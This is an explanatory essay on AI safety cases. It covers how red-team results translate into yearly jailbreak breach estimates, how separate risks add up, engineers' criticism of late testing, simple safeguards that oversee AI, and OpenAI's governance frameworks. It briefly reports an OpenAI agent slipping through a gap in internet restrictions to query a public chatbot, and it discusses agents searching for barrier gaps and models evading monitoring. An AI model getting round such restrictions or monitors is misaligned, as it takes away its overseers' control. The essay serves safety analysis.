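Of the limit of 2.9 breaches a year, 2 come from the two attackers who continue past the test's 40 hours. If nobody continued past 40 hours, the limit would be 1 breach a year. With 200 attacks and the original proportion of attackers continuing past 40 hours, it would be 29.

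The argument therefore still needs an upper limit on the number of attacks and on the share that last longer than the test. A published jailbreak raises every attacker's chance of success, so the developer also has to assume that attackers gain nothing from one another's work or use a value of q that accounts for what they gain.

The number of attacks would be irrelevant only if no attacker within the stated limits could succeed and nobody exceeded those limits. A proof can establish the first condition for a narrow set of inputs. Red-team testing can't establish it, because even after 59 failed attempts by testers, each attacker could still have up to a 5 percent chance of success. With 1,000 attackers, that could mean 50 breaches.

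After converting both claims to yearly numbers, the developer has to estimate the harm from each kind of failure before adding them together. An accident typically gives one harmful answer to somebody who did not ask for it, while a universal jailbreak can give an attacker almost any answer. The developer must also avoid counting attacks twice, which could happen if it measured the accident rate on real traffic that included attackers' requests.

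### Whether acceptable risks remain acceptable together

*Safety case template for frontier AI* needs a similar premise because it divides the overall risk into areas such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The developer has to show that the list covers every major area, and that risks acceptable on their own do not add up to an unacceptable total. Under the template, developers would rely on assessments by third parties, including governments, to show this.

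If the limit is 0.1D a year, four areas with an expected harm of 0.04D each would all pass separately, but their total of 0.16D would exceed the limit. Verbal ratings can't be added this way, so nobody can calculate whether four "low" risks together make a "low" or a "medium" one.

A developer can reduce the problem by dividing the acceptable harm between accidents and attacks in advance. Suppose it allows 0.05D a year for each. In the example with 0.218 breaches from 20 attacks, each attack adds 0.0109D on average, so the allowance covers only four attacks a year. Reviewers can then dispute that number instead of the meaning of "unacceptable". The division is still a value judgement, and a developer could be tempted to give the largest share to whichever risk it finds hardest to reduce.

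### Criticism from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues object that safety cases for frontier AI justify release mainly by testing a finished model and finding no serious problem. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because test planes do not crash. They want developers to begin by identifying hazards and setting an acceptable level of risk, and to maintain the safety case from early development until the system is retired. Otherwise it can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made.

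Safety cases and security cases have historically been separate, despite efforts to integrate them. AI developers who want one argument to cover both accidents and attacks therefore have less established practice to draw on than they might expect from the term "safety case".

The criticism of late testing is persuasive, since flaws can arise long before a model is finished. But Adelard points out that a good development process gives less assurance for a trained model than for conventional software. Developers rely heavily on tests partly because they have few alternatives.

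OpenAI's September guidelines partly meet the objection, although OpenAI does not present them as a reply. They add checks on training data, written dissents and approval by senior leaders. But they apply only to reinforcement learning, so they may be open to another objection from Feakins and colleagues, that separate safety cases for separate stages can miss how the stages affect one another.

Bloomfield and Rushby focus on the whole system. *Safety case template for frontier AI* describes their approach as a "dependability" perspective, in which simpler systems oversee and safeguard the AI. A simple safeguard is easier to analyse than a language model. It can also prevent harm whatever caused the failure, like the mechanical stop on the cooling valve.

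Suppose an AI agent tries to make 1,000 forbidden network connections a year, and a barrier wrongly allows 1 in 100,000. If the attempts are random, the developer can expect 0.01 failures a year, or one a century. That calculation is no longer valid if the agent searches for connections the barrier wrongly allows, so the developer then also needs a security analysis of the barrier.

In September 2026, an agent at OpenAI got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, according to thezvi. Simpler safeguards are still easier to inspect and repair than a model, so the incident does not refute the case for them.

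The approach is harder to apply to the hypothetical assistant because no simple device can reliably recognise a dangerous recipe, and the assistant's trained filter may share the model's weaknesses.

### Legal requirements

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how one developer interprets its legal duties. OpenAI wrote it to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and other frontier AI laws.

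The framework covers "foreseeable and material" risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. It gives numbers for how severe the harm must be, but no probability for how likely it must be beyond the words "foreseeable and material."

OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Where practical, it expresses the risk as a tier that describes what a model can do or help someone else do. In the middle tier for biological and chemical threats, for example, a model gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 would. In the highest tier for loss of control, monitoring a model and its reasoning cannot reliably rule out that the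 model is evading human control.

These tiers mostly describe capability. They can indicate how many people might be able to cause harm, because a model that helps novices gives more people that ability than one that helps only experts. They do not show how many people would try or how likely safeguards would be to stop them.

OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a threshold through a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. It treats the result of a single attempt to bring out a model's capabilities as a lower limit on what the model can do. It also includes safety margins, and has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule that out. This approach is cautious, but it does not quantify the remaining probability of harm.

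OpenAI reads Californian and European requirements as calling for estimates that a developer can express as ratings and justify in writing. The framework does not set a maximum failure rate or an acceptable yearly probability of catastrophe. OpenAI's separate *Preparedness Framework* uses a similar test, stated in words, under which the company does not deploy a model with High capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks.

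OpenAI also records why it considers a risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that justification. A claim based on red teaming should similarly list the events that would invalidate it. These written reasons can be more useful than an old number if they are specific enough for someone to notice when they no longer apply.

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human capabilities. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text, as one of the common benchmarks. Regulators could compare perplexity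 across companies more easily than a verbal rating, but two models with the same perplexity can have very different safeguards. A perplexity limit could therefore determine when a developer must produce a safety case, but it could not show that the model is safe enough.
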